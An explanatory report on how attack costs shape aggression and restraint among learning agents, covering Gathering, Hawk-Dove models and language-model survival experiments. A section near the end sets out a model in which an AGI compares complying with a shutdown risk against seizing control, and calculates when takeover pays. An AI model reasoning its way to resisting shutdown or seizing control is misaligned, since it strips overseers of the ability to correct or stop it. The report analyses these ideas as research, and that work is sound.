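# Costly Aggression and Learned Restraint in Multi-Agent Environments

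## What the question is and how it is studied

A multi-agent environment is a simulated world, with its own rules, available actions and rewards, in which several artificial agents act and learn at the same time. In a simple example, two agents share a patch of apples, and each earns a point for every apple it collects. Each also carries a beam that can knock the other out of play for a while, leaving the attacker alone with the apples until its rival returns. The designer has to decide what penalty, if any, an attack carries. There might be no penalty, a loss of one point per shot, or a heavy loss for an agent that starts a fight and comes off worse. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents a game of this kind, called Gathering, in which attacks carry no penalty.

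In multi-agent environments, some agents learn to attack and some hold back. The first question is whether they hold back only where the designer has penalized attacking. The second is whether a penalty strong enough to stop the attacks also suppresses the cooperation that the researcher hoped to observe, or produces something that only resembles it.

### How the agents learn

After each step, the environment gives every agent a number, its reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward r that arrives t steps from now enters the sum as γ^t · r, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the default in the Gathering experiments, an apple 100 steps away is worth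 about 0.37 of an apple now. Discounting affects aggression because an agent that knocks out a rival gets no reward for the shot itself and benefits only through the apples it collects afterwards. Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted the future less steeply were more likely to attack.

In most of the experiments the agents are independent learners. Each runs its own learning algorithm on its own rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) also calls such an agent a naive learner, because it ignores how a change in its own policy will change what the others learn. It can still learn to avoid a rival that shoots back, but only after being shot has affected its own rewards often enough. Because all the agents are learning at once, each one's environment keeps changing.

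An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Learning agents may not settle at one, and an equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it.

This research also uses evolved agents and language-model agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of over 60,000 agents with no reward function. Parents pass on mutated copies of their networks. An attack kills every agent in the 3×3 square in front of the attacker, who can then eat what the dead were carrying. Any cost of attacking takes the form of reduced survival or fewer offspring. Language-model agents start with a policy from earlier training, and the researcher gives them a written description of the world and its actions. They encounter costs through that description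 and through what happens to them after they act.

### The dilemma underneath

The standard model of the apple patch is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each make one choice. Here, "cooperate" means holding fire and "defect" means attacking. The numbers are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | The other holds fire | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 3 | 0 |
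| Attack | 5 | 1 |

The four payoffs are conventionally called temptation (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff, which goes to a cooperator who is exploited (S = 0). In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. A game of this form is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R > P), more than being exploited (R > S) and more than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 against 5). The fourth condition is that agents have at least one of two motives to defect. These are greed, where attacking a peaceful partner pays more than joining it in peace (T > R), and fear, where fighting back pays more than being exploited (P > S).

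The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, greed and fear. Attacking earns 2 more points against a peaceful partner and 1 more against an aggressive one, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get if both stayed peaceful. Either motive can also occur alone. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) describes greed without fear as the game called Chicken, and fear without greed as the Stag Hunt. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) lists the equilibria for players who stick to one choice: in Chicken, one defects and the other cooperates, while in the Stag Hunt, either both cooperate or both defect. A measure that removes only fear therefore still leaves at least one player with a reason to attack.

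A fight in a simulated world involves more than a single choice. An agent has to find its rival, turn, aim and fire, and it may do this often or seldom. A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma played out over many steps, where cooperating and defecting are whole policies. To test whether a world is one, Leibo and colleagues sorted trained policies into peaceful and aggressive sets by a measure such as the rate of beam use. They then played the policies against each other and entered the average long-run rewards in a table like the one above. The world is a sequential social dilemma if those payoffs meet the four conditions.

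The payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so Hughes and colleagues replaced it with two curves showing how the average payoffs to a cooperator and to a defector change with the number of cooperators. Greed means that defecting has the higher payoff when many others cooperate, and fear means that it has the higher payoff when few do. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to define its dilemmas. It places current language models in these dilemmas, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five that must work out hidden rules while sharing a resource. In its apple-harvesting world, every team eventually exhausted the supply.

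With the extra steps, unlike in the payoff table, other agents have time to respond to an attack before the episode ends. Agents must also learn how to carry out a choice while they learn which choice earns more reward, so they can settle on one course of action simply because it is easier to learn. In Gathering, the peaceful course is easier to learn because picking apples requires almost no attention to the rival, while hitting the rival requires a good deal.

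### What a low attack count can mean

Most experiments measure aggression by counting. Leibo and colleagues counted beam firings and divided by the time both agents were in play. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used a "peace" score, the average number of agents not knocked out at each step. A missed shot raises the first measure but does not change the second. Neither measure shows why an agent is not shooting.

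Restraint, in the sense that matters here, is not using a harmful action that the agent is able to use and would gain from if nothing were done in return. Four other things produce the same low count:

- Deterrence by a price: each shot costs the agent 3 points and wins it 2, so it stops shooting.
- Inability to attack: in Gathering, agents with smaller neural networks attacked less, which Leibo and colleagues explain by the difficulty of learning to aim.
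- Nothing to gain: the agents of Perolat and colleagues gave up their beams early in training, while apples were plentiful and a knockout brought no benefit.
- General inactivity: in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), a price that rose too high before the agents had learned the task taught them to avoid combat, until nearly every episode ran out of time.

Under the condition "if nothing were done in return", an agent counts as restrained if it holds fire because its target would shoot back, but not if it holds fire because the environment penalizes shooting. In the second case, shooting would leave the agent worse off even if the target did nothing. Someone could reasonably call both deterrence, but the distinction is useful because the dispute is over whether the designer has to supply the penalty.

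Counting attacks does not show why agents refrain from them. Removing the penalty for attacking shows whether it was deterring them, and giving them an easy target shows whether they are able to attack. Making food scarce shows whether they merely had nothing to gain. Agents in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues had little reason to fight until they depleted the shared apples, which regrow faster when more of them remain nearby. They then learned that tagging a rival saved the last apples for themselves, and fighting spread. A researcher who had stopped the run at episode 900, before the shortage, would have concluded that the agents were peaceful.

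Researchers can detect inactivity by counting an agent's other actions as well as its attacks. *RLVP* (2026) describes an extreme case, the "inaction trap", in which training on a penalty alone, with no reward for finishing the task, reduced task success to zero in every run. An agent can also be inactive without any penalty. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put pairs of language-model agents in a world with no food, where each could attack the other or share energy with it. Neither OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nor Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ever attacked, but GPT-4.1 also never shared, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3% of trials. An attack count alone would not distinguish the two models, although only Claude 3.5 Haiku showed any sign of regard for the other agent.

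### Kinds of cost

"Making aggression costly" can mean at least four things, which affect different cells of the payoff table. The last column shows the result of each for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Cost | Who pays, and when | What it does to the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Attack fee | The attacker, at every attack, whatever follows | Lowers 5 and 1. A fee between 1 and 2 removes fear and leaves greed; above 2 it removes both |
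| Injury cost | An agent that loses a fight in which the other fought back | Lowers 1 only. An average injury above 1 removes fear; greed survives at any size |
| Victim's loss | The target | Lowers 0 and 1 equally. Attacking still pays more, however large the loss |
| Sanction | An agent that another agent harms in response to what it did | Nothing within a single round; the effect depends on what others do next |

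A fee of 1.5 turns the game into Chicken, where one agent still attacks and the other is better off putting up with it. An injury cost has the same effect. The resulting game has the structure of Hawk-Dove, which biologists use to argue that costly fighting becomes rare. Harm to the victim gives a self-interested attacker no reason to stop, so making the beam more destructive increases the victim's loss without penalizing the agent that fires it.

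Real environments often mix these kinds. Hughes and colleagues give their agents a fining beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and the user loses nothing if it misses. That one action combines something close to an attack fee, a large loss for the victim and, if the target has been taking too many apples, a sanction. Perolat and colleagues deliberately avoided fines. Their beam removes the target for 25 steps and changes nobody's score directly, so the attacker loses only the time it spends chasing and aiming instead of eating. They argue that this is more realistic because the effect happens inside the game.

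Whether a shot is aggression or a sanction depends on what came before it, and an attack count doesn't record that. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes one member of an alliance that stayed more aggressive than its partners, at a cost to itself and in line with the alliance's aims, and interprets this as altruistic punishment. That interpretation may be right, but it depends on the alliance and the cost, because the shots themselves look like any others.

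Calling a cost "built in" is also ambiguous. The designer may have written it into the rewards, as with the 1 point for a fine. Adding penalties in this way to steer what agents learn is called cost-shaping. Or the cost may arise from what other agents do, as when a target shoots back or a neighbour punishes. The designer makes the first of these possible by giving the target a beam, but the reward function has no term for the attack. The time lost to aiming doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it follows from the rules of movement and no other agent inflicts it.

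### Three positions

One position is that agents learn restraint only if the environment penalizes attacks. The evidence for it comes from how independent learners behave without intervention. Du and colleagues conclude that training each agent on its own reward is unlikely to end well in a social dilemma, and that "additional mechanisms are typically required". *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) likewise states that simultaneous learning often drives agents into mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives. The payoff table shows why. But penalties on attacks are only one kind of additional mechanism. The methods that Du and colleagues review include contracts, reputations, gifts of reward and preferences about how others fare, so their survey is better evidence that something must be added than that attacks must be penalized.

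Others hold that restraint can arise without such a penalty, and Du and colleagues describe two possible examples. Agents trained with LOLA, a learning algorithm from 2018, anticipate their partner's next learning update and come to return good treatment and punish bad. In the classifier norm model of 2023, agents observe who zaps whom, learn what their group disapproves of, and join in the zapping. In both cases, other agents punish misconduct, but the second still depends on design choices, since the zap carries a negative reward and the agents have a built-in motive to sanction as their group does. Language models are a third possible example. In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, the list of actions gives an energy loss for moving and reproducing but none for attacking. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of the trials without food, and the two Claude models attacked in none.

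The remaining position, which is compatible with either of the others, is methodological: penalizing attacks interferes with the behavior researchers want to observe. Hughes and colleagues made a related argument against training agents on the group's joint reward, which in their words "assumes away the problem of emergent altruism". They were objecting to shared rewards, and their own environments include a beam that agents are penalized for firing, so their argument applies only loosely to attack penalties. Extending it to them is still plausible, because *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that social terms added to an agent's reward change what independent learners converge to, and there is no obvious reason why a penalty should be different.

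How much this matters depends on the researcher's aim. An engineer who wants peaceful agents adds the penalty because it changes the result. Leibo and colleagues and Perolat and colleagues say they aim to find out what behaviour emerges when agents learn in one another's presence, and an unexamined penalty partly determines that behaviour in advance. Their approach still allows a penalty that the researcher varies between runs, down to zero. The penalty becomes a problem when it is the same in every run and the researcher attributes the peace to the agents.

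## The argument that costly fighting becomes rare

The idea that agents hold back when fighting is costly comes from biology. Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks clash antlers but do not strike a rival that turns away and exposes its flank. This restraint needs explaining because the winner gains mates or territory, so natural selection could favor males that injure their rivals. The accepted explanation was that a species whose males maimed each other would not survive. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted that selection for the good of the species was strong enough to produce this restraint, and looked for a reason why limited fighting benefits the individual.

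In a simulation of animal contests, two opponents took turns choosing harmless tactics, dangerous tactics or retreat. Winning added 60 points to an animal's score, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of causing such an injury. Each pairing of five strategies was run 2,000 times. An animal that always fought dangerously gained an average of 80 points against one that fled at the first dangerous move, but lost an average of 19.5 against another like itself. The animal that fled gained an average of 19.5 against the dangerous fighter, so it did better in a population of such fighters. All-out fighting therefore could not persist as the norm, but a strategy of hitting back only when attacked could.

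Maynard Smith also reduced the problem to two strategies in the Hawk-Dove game. In an interview on Web of Stories, he recalls inventing the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, while working on Price's idea about retaliation.

### The Hawk-Dove game

Two agents meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove shares the prize with another Dove and leaves unharmed when it meets a Hawk. When two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser loses C from injury. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) credits this form of the game to a 1976 paper by Maynard Smith and Parker. The payoffs are for the player who chooses the row.

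| | The other plays Hawk | The other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

A strategy here is what the previous section called a policy.

The argument that fighting becomes rare rests on four premises:

- An agent that attacks risks the injury itself.
- Losing a fight costs more than the prize is worth, usually because the agent has a future to protect.
- Behavior responds to that cost, through selection or through learning.
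- Agents attack to win the prize, and an agent that backs off loses nothing else.

If these hold, fighting pays while few others fight and stops paying once many do. To say where the population settles, Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(I, J) for the average payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of these is true:

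- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

In the second case, a newcomer does as well as the residents while it is rare, but worse once it starts meeting copies of itself.

Now let h be the share of Hawks in the population. A Hawk earns h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V on average, and a Dove earns (1 − h)V/2. Subtracting one from the other gives the Hawk's advantage:

(V − hC)/2

This is positive when h is below V/C and negative when h is above it, so the share of Hawks moves toward V/C from either side. If C is no larger than V, Hawks never earn less than Doves, and everyone ends up a Hawk. The same result holds if each individual mixes, playing Hawk with probability V/C. Against a newcomer that plays Hawk with another probability j, the mixer earns C(V/C − j)²/2 more than the newcomer earns against itself, which satisfies the second condition. For larger groups, *Evolutionary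 dynamics of N-person Hawk-Dove games* (2017) also describes a critical fighting cost, below which Doves die out and above which they coexist with Hawks.

### What a higher injury cost does

With a prize of V = 2, the formulas give the following.

| Injury cost C | Share of Hawks | Meetings that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 |
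| 10 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.9 |

Raising the injury penalty C doesn't change the agents' behavior until C exceeds 2. Up to that point every meeting is still a fight, and the average payoff falls from 1 at C = 0 to 0 at C = 2. A designer who adds a penalty in this range only lowers the agents' payoffs. Above C = 2 the average payoff rises again, but it doesn't return to its C = 1 level until C = 4. However large C becomes, the average stays below the 1 that agents get when fights carry no penalty, because some Hawks always remain and some of them get hurt.

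Fights also become rare faster than attacks do. At C = 20 only 1 meeting in 100 ends in a fight, but 1 agent in 10 plays Hawk, and 19 per cent of meetings include at least one Hawk. In most of those the other agent gives up the prize. A researcher who counts injuries would call this population peaceful, but one who counts attacks might not. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, similarly complains that the simplest biological models predict some restraint but far more fighting than would be good for the population. A Hawk's average loss to injury per meeting is hC/2, which equals V/2 wherever C is above V, so it is the same at C = 20 as at C = 4.

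The share V/C also describes a large population whose members meet at random, whereas many experiments have only two agents. Two learning agents can instead end up at the lopsided equilibrium of Chicken, where one always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) reports on two agents trained to reach their targets without colliding. Although they started from symmetric positions, one learned to drive straight at its target every time, and the other learned to go around and accept a small penalty. In the Hawk-Dove game, such a pair never fights, but only the Dove holds back, and the Hawk takes the whole prize at every meeting.

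### Adding an attack fee

In the standard game, a Hawk loses nothing by attacking a Dove. Suppose that attacking also reduces a Hawk's payoff by k at every meeting. The figures below are calculated from the payoff table, not taken from a published model.

The fee comes off both of the Hawk's payoffs, so its advantage becomes (V − hC)/2 − k. That is zero when

h = (V − 2k)/C

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone plays Hawk, and if it gives less than 0, nobody does. With V = 2:

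| Fee k | Hawks at C = 4 | Average payoff | Hawks at C = 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fee of V/2 ends attacks altogether, whatever the injury cost. An injury cost of any finite size only makes them rarer, because only another Hawk can injure a Hawk. As Hawks become rare, the risk of injury falls, and a lone Hawk among Doves takes every prize without any risk. The fee still applies to the lone Hawk and cancels the V/2 it gains by taking the whole prize instead of half.

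Hawks' survival depends on when they incur the costs of fighting, not on whether winners incur them as well as losers. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) gives the winner and the loser of a fight separate costs. If each Hawk wins half its fights, the two costs add up to a larger C, and some Hawks survive.

A fee can also be too small. At C = 1, a fee of 0.5 reduces the average payoff to zero without preventing a single fight. With no injury cost, everyone attacks at any fee below 1 and nobody attacks above it. A designer raising the fee might see no change in attacks over a long range and then see them all stop at once. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) treats this tuning as a control problem, in which a principal adjusts the Hawk-Dove payoffs to push the population toward the equilibrium the principal prefers.

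### Attackers who run little risk

The game assumes that two Hawks are evenly matched. Suppose instead that one of them wins with probability w. Against an opponent that fights back, it can expect wV − (1 − w)C, and it gets 0 by leaving. Fighting therefore pays whenever

w > C/(V + C)

With V = 2, an agent must win more than 67 per cent of its fights to gain on average when C = 4, and more than 91 per cent when C = 20. Raising the injury cost makes the agent more selective about whom it attacks, but it still gains on average from fights it is sufficiently likely to win.

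Chimpanzees appear to fight this way. Wrangham's *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing* explains this with the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, which holds that selection favors killing members of neighboring groups when the killers can do it safely. *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* (Wrangham and Glowacki, 2012) reviews the evidence from five long-term field sites. Lethal attacks typically happen when several males come across a lone male, or a lone mother with her young. Some attackers hold the victim down while the others beat and bite it. The victims suffer broken bones and torn flesh, while the worst wounds observers have seen on the killers are scratches. Wrangham and Glowacki found no sign that chimpanzees reward those who join in or punish those who stay away.

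These killings are a problem for the claim that dangerous weapons produce restraint, because the injuries are severe and only the victims suffer them. They are less of a problem for the underlying logic. When two chimpanzee parties of similar strength meet, they scream and charge but rarely touch, as the Hawk-Dove game would predict. Maynard Smith and Price also expected animals to judge an opponent through harmless sparring and withdraw from one that is clearly stronger. Many unequal fights would then end without injury, but only if the weaker animal can get away, which the chimpanzees' victims usually cannot do.

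Researchers disagree about how far the evidence supports an evolved tendency to kill. Scientific American's *Anthropologist Finds Flaw in Claim that Chimp Raids Are “Adaptive”* covers an objection to the view that chimpanzees have an innate predisposition to kill outsiders even without immediate competition for resources. Whoever is right, the point about costs requires only that attackers can choose to attack when they are unlikely to get hurt.

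A simulated world can create such occasions without the designer intending it, for example with a weapon that disables targets before they can respond. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from attacks in their evolved populations, without changing any fee, a single hit was no longer always fatal. Attacks became considerably less frequent, and the populations grew larger. Bejjani and colleagues attribute the drop in attacks to selection, which favors weaker attacks less because they are less useful. Victims that survive a first hit might also hit back, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

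### Fighters with nothing to lose

Grafen defines C as the number of offspring an animal can still expect if it backs off, minus the number it can expect if it fights and loses. If losing means death, C is the value of the rest of the animal's life, and the condition C > V means that the rest of its life must be worth more than the prize.

Maynard Smith and Price recognized that their result depended on animals having later chances to mate. In their simulation, an animal that retreated unhurt scored 0, which represented a male that still had such chances. If retreat scored −100, the same as a serious injury, all-out fighting would be the best strategy. This would fit a species whose males fight only once in their lives, with all their chances to mate depending on the outcome. A score of −500 for serious injury would suit a long-lived animal and favor even more caution. Enquist and Leimar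 developed the point in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), with a model in which a fight continues until one side gives up or dies. The value of the prize relative to the value of the future was an important factor in the outcome.

Grafen added that peace can itself make the future worthless for some animals. Under one convention, territory owners will fight to keep their territories but intruders always withdraw, so no fights occur. Maynard Smith and Parker had shown that this convention is stable when V < C. But if territories last for years, vacancies are rare and only owners breed, an intruder that respects the convention will probably never breed. Losing a fight, even fatally, leaves it hardly worse off than backing down, so C approaches zero for that animal and the convention collapses. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It doesn't arise when the animals that defer now will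 be deferred to later, as when the young defer to the old.

The value of a reinforcement learner's future reward depends on the discount factor and the time left in the episode. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and would lose all future reward if it lost a fight. That future reward is worth about 100 points at γ = 0.99 and about 10 at γ = 0.9. If the agent has even odds against an opponent that also fights, an immediate prize of 20 points is worth fighting for at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. In the last few steps of an episode, it is worth fighting for at both discount factors. If a knocked-out agent returns after 25 steps, C is at most 25 points at any discount factor, because the loser misses only those steps' rewards.

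Patience discourages attacks only if losing a fight puts later rewards at risk. In Gathering, the later rewards came from attacking, so more patient agents attacked more.

### What agents know about the cost

The evolutionary version of the argument doesn't require agents to know anything, because injured Hawks leave fewer offspring and the share of Hawks falls. Independent learners, however, need experience of losing, and they get less of it as they become more restrained. At C = 20, a population at the Hawk-Dove equilibrium has one fight per 100 meetings. An agent that has stopped fighting will learn very little about whether fighting has since become less harmful, so it may stay restrained even if it has. An agent that has attacked only Doves has no evidence that attacking is dangerous.

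An agent that knows the size of C must also guess whether its opponent will fight. Maynard Smith and Price noticed that if animals avoid reckless fighters, others have a reason to bluff by looking reckless, and once many do so, there is a benefit to challenging them. A credible signal has to be hard to fake. They suggested musth as an example, a periodic state in male elephants in which a dark secretion runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

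Better information can also lead to more fights. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the Hawk-Dove game with bystanders that watch contests and adjust their behavior toward the contestants. Escalated fights became more common than in the original game. One possible explanation is that winning in front of an audience discourages future opponents, in addition to securing the prize. Bystanders can thus raise V as well as spread information about C.

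### Attacking out of fear

A Dove that meets a Hawk loses the prize and nothing else. This assumption does a lot of work. Suppose that a Dove that comes under attack also suffers a loss L before it can get away. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of Hawks becomes

h = V/(C − 2L)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With V = 2 and C = 10, it rises from 0.2 at L = 0 to 0.33 at L = 2 and reaches 1 at L = 4. At that point running away is as bad as fighting, and an injury cost five times the size of the prize no longer restrains anybody. If L is larger still, everyone remains a Hawk.

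Maynard Smith and Price identified a related exception. If each dangerous move had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, instead of 10 per cent, all-out fighting would become stable, because whoever struck first would usually end the contest. They called such policies "Pre-emptive Strike". They argued that species with such dangerous weapons are probably rare, because the weapons would also kill the attacker's relatives and selection would act against them. This argument doesn't apply to independent reinforcement learners, which have no relatives.

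Two agents that would both prefer peace may still attack, even with no prize to win, because each fears that the other will attack first. Game theorists call this a Hobbesian trap, and it gets worse the more an agent stands to lose from being attacked. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) analyzes an agent that wants only to survive and has located another agent nearby. It can strike, collaborate or do neither. In one worked case, the neighbor is certain to keep attacking and nobody else interferes. Over three steps, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

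Dam's main result concerns the possibility that an agent deciding whether to strike has not noticed another agent, which might punish those who strike or help those who don't. Striking remains the better choice under every belief about what the unnoticed agent might do only if the first agent puts the chance of interference at 0.445 or less. Over two hundred later steps, the limit drops to 0.039. This is a limited objection to the claim that fear alone justifies a first strike, because an agent that believes bystanders are harmless, or hostile to everyone equally, can still have good reason to strike. Dam stresses that arguments for holding back are limited in the same way. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume that the agents know everyone who is present. Most experiments on learned aggression also have a fixed set of agents, so the ordinary reasoning about fear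 applies to them in full unless the agents themselves can punish a first strike.

### The argument applied to artificial agents

Writers on advanced AI have used the same reasoning, mostly to explain why conflict might happen. The Metasophist's blog post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* assumes that rational parties go to war only if their losses would not be overwhelming and they cannot reach an enforceable agreement. The post argues that losing some software does little harm because it is nearly free to copy, and that undetectable systems would make agreements hard to enforce. The argument is informal and has no model behind it, but for many simulated agents, destroying one copy may already do almost no harm to its side.

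Agents may also fight even when the cost is high. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, define costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than some available alternative. They argue that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, might not avoid it. In the Hawk-Dove game, for example, two Hawks that meet would both be better off sharing the prize, but at equilibrium they fight because neither can commit to sharing before it knows what the other will do.

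The claim that only a cost makes peace stable appears most directly in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In this model an AGI earns r per step, and at each step its human overseers may shut it down with probability q. It can instead seize control once, at a cost C, and run forever. Complying is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − q)), and seizing control is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. Setting the two equal gives the cost below which confrontation pays:

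C* = γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − q))

With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, C* is about 49, so the agent would give up as much as 49 steps' worth of reward to remove the threat. At γ = 0.9, C* is slightly below zero, and the agent would not attack even if doing so carried no penalty. As in Gathering, the more patient agent is more aggressive, because attacking protects its future reward.

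Saklakov then adds humans who reason about the agent in return, and argues that peace can last only if attacking leaves the agent worse off. If the agent "loses nothing by attempting takeover", then "no stable cooperative equilibrium exists", because either the agent attacks first or the humans expect this and shut it down first.

Saklakov's C is an attack fee in this report's terms, since the agent incurs it once and in every case. The model contains no injury cost, because an attempted takeover always succeeds. It represents an aligned agent, one whose objectives rule out harming humans, as an agent facing an enormous or infinite fee. This treats an aversion to doing harm as equivalent to a penalty for it, so the model cannot show whether restraint requires an external penalty. The formal results also cover only one artificial agent facing one human authority, and Saklakov leaves worlds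 with several artificial agents to future work.

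## Costs to the attacker and losses to the victim

"Costly conflict" can mean that fighting causes large losses for the attacker or for the victim. In the Hawk-Dove argument, fighting is rare if the attacker's own risk is large enough. Leibo and colleagues, however, use "conflict-cost" for the length of time a victim spends out of play in Gathering, their apple-picking game. When they lengthened that time, agents attacked more.

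The two results are compatible, and seem contradictory only because they use the same word differently. Removing the victim for longer hurts the victim without harming the attacker. In Gathering, the attacker also benefits because it gets apples the victim would otherwise have collected.

### How Gathering works

Two agents move around a grid on which apples grow. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. At each time step it takes one of eight actions: moving in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing its beam or standing still. Collecting an apple earns 1 point. The apple then disappears and grows back after a set number of frames, N_apple, so a larger N_apple makes apples scarcer.

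The beam travels straight ahead of the agent. Two hits remove a rival from the game for N_tagged frames. Neither agent gains or loses points when this happens.

Training ran for 40 million steps, divided into 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The agents use Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate. To keep the agents exploring, the training procedure also makes them act at random, at every step at first and at one step in ten by the end. Firing the beam is one of eight actions, so an agent that had learned never to attack would still fire at about 1 step in 80 late in training.

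Leibo and colleagues repeated the training with different values of N_apple and N_tagged and recorded how often the agents fired. Agents fired more when apples took longer to grow back (higher N_apple) and when a tagged rival stayed away for longer (higher N_tagged). These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose. If agents had been learning from experience that fights were a mistake, the rate should have fallen in at least some of these environments.

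### Why longer removals bring more attacks

Whether an attacker gains apples overall depends on how long its rival is removed. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from the experiment, suppose that 0.4 new apples appear per step and that one agent working alone could collect all of them. Two peaceful agents then get 0.2 each per step. If landing two hits takes 15 steps, during which the attacker picks nothing, it gives up 15 × 0.2 = 3 apples. While its rival is away, it collects an extra 0.2 apples per step. A 10-step removal therefore brings in 2 extra apples, for a net loss of 1, while a 50-step removal brings in 10, for a net gain of 7.

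In general, the gain from one successful attack is

N_tagged × (rate alone − rate when sharing) − (steps spent aiming) × (rate when sharing)

The length of the removal appears only in the part of the calculation that covers the attacker's benefit. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of abundance, assuming that no agent can pick more than 0.4 apples per step.

| New apples per step | Rate when sharing | Rate alone | Net gain, 10-step removal | Net gain, 50-step removal |
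|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1 | +7 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |

In the last row, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so neither gains from the other's absence, however long it lasts. This matches what Leibo and colleagues found where apples were most abundant. Apples there grew back faster than one agent could collect them, and even agents that weighed future rewards heavily did not learn to attack.

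In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, increasing the victim's loss did not change the attacker's payoff against a peaceful target. In Gathering, it raises that payoff because the attacker gains the harvest that the victim loses. Longer removals therefore increase both the prize and the loser's loss, so they cannot push the game past the Hawk-Dove threshold at which fighting becomes rare.

Although both agents carry beams, the threat of a longer removal does not give them a reason to hold fire, because holding fire gives no protection. When Leibo and colleagues played peaceful policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals against aggressive ones from worlds with scarce apples and long removals, most of the resulting dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both fear and greed are motives. Two aggressive agents usually took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone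 to pick apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had any. An agent with an armed neighbor risks removal whether or not it attacks, whereas an injury cost falls only on agents that fight.

In the scarcest world in the table, a fee of 7 points per successful attack would cancel the benefit of a 50-step removal. If the removal lasted 100 steps, the fee would have to be 17 points. A designer who made the beam more destructive to discourage its use would therefore also have to raise the fee to keep the incentive to attack unchanged.

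### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the world the same. In the apple calculation, whether an attack is worthwhile can depend on the agent's patience. With the default discount factor of 0.99, the 50-step removal in the scarcest world has a present value of about 4 apples, counting from the moment the attacker starts to aim. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth about −1.2 apples, so the agent does better if it keeps picking.

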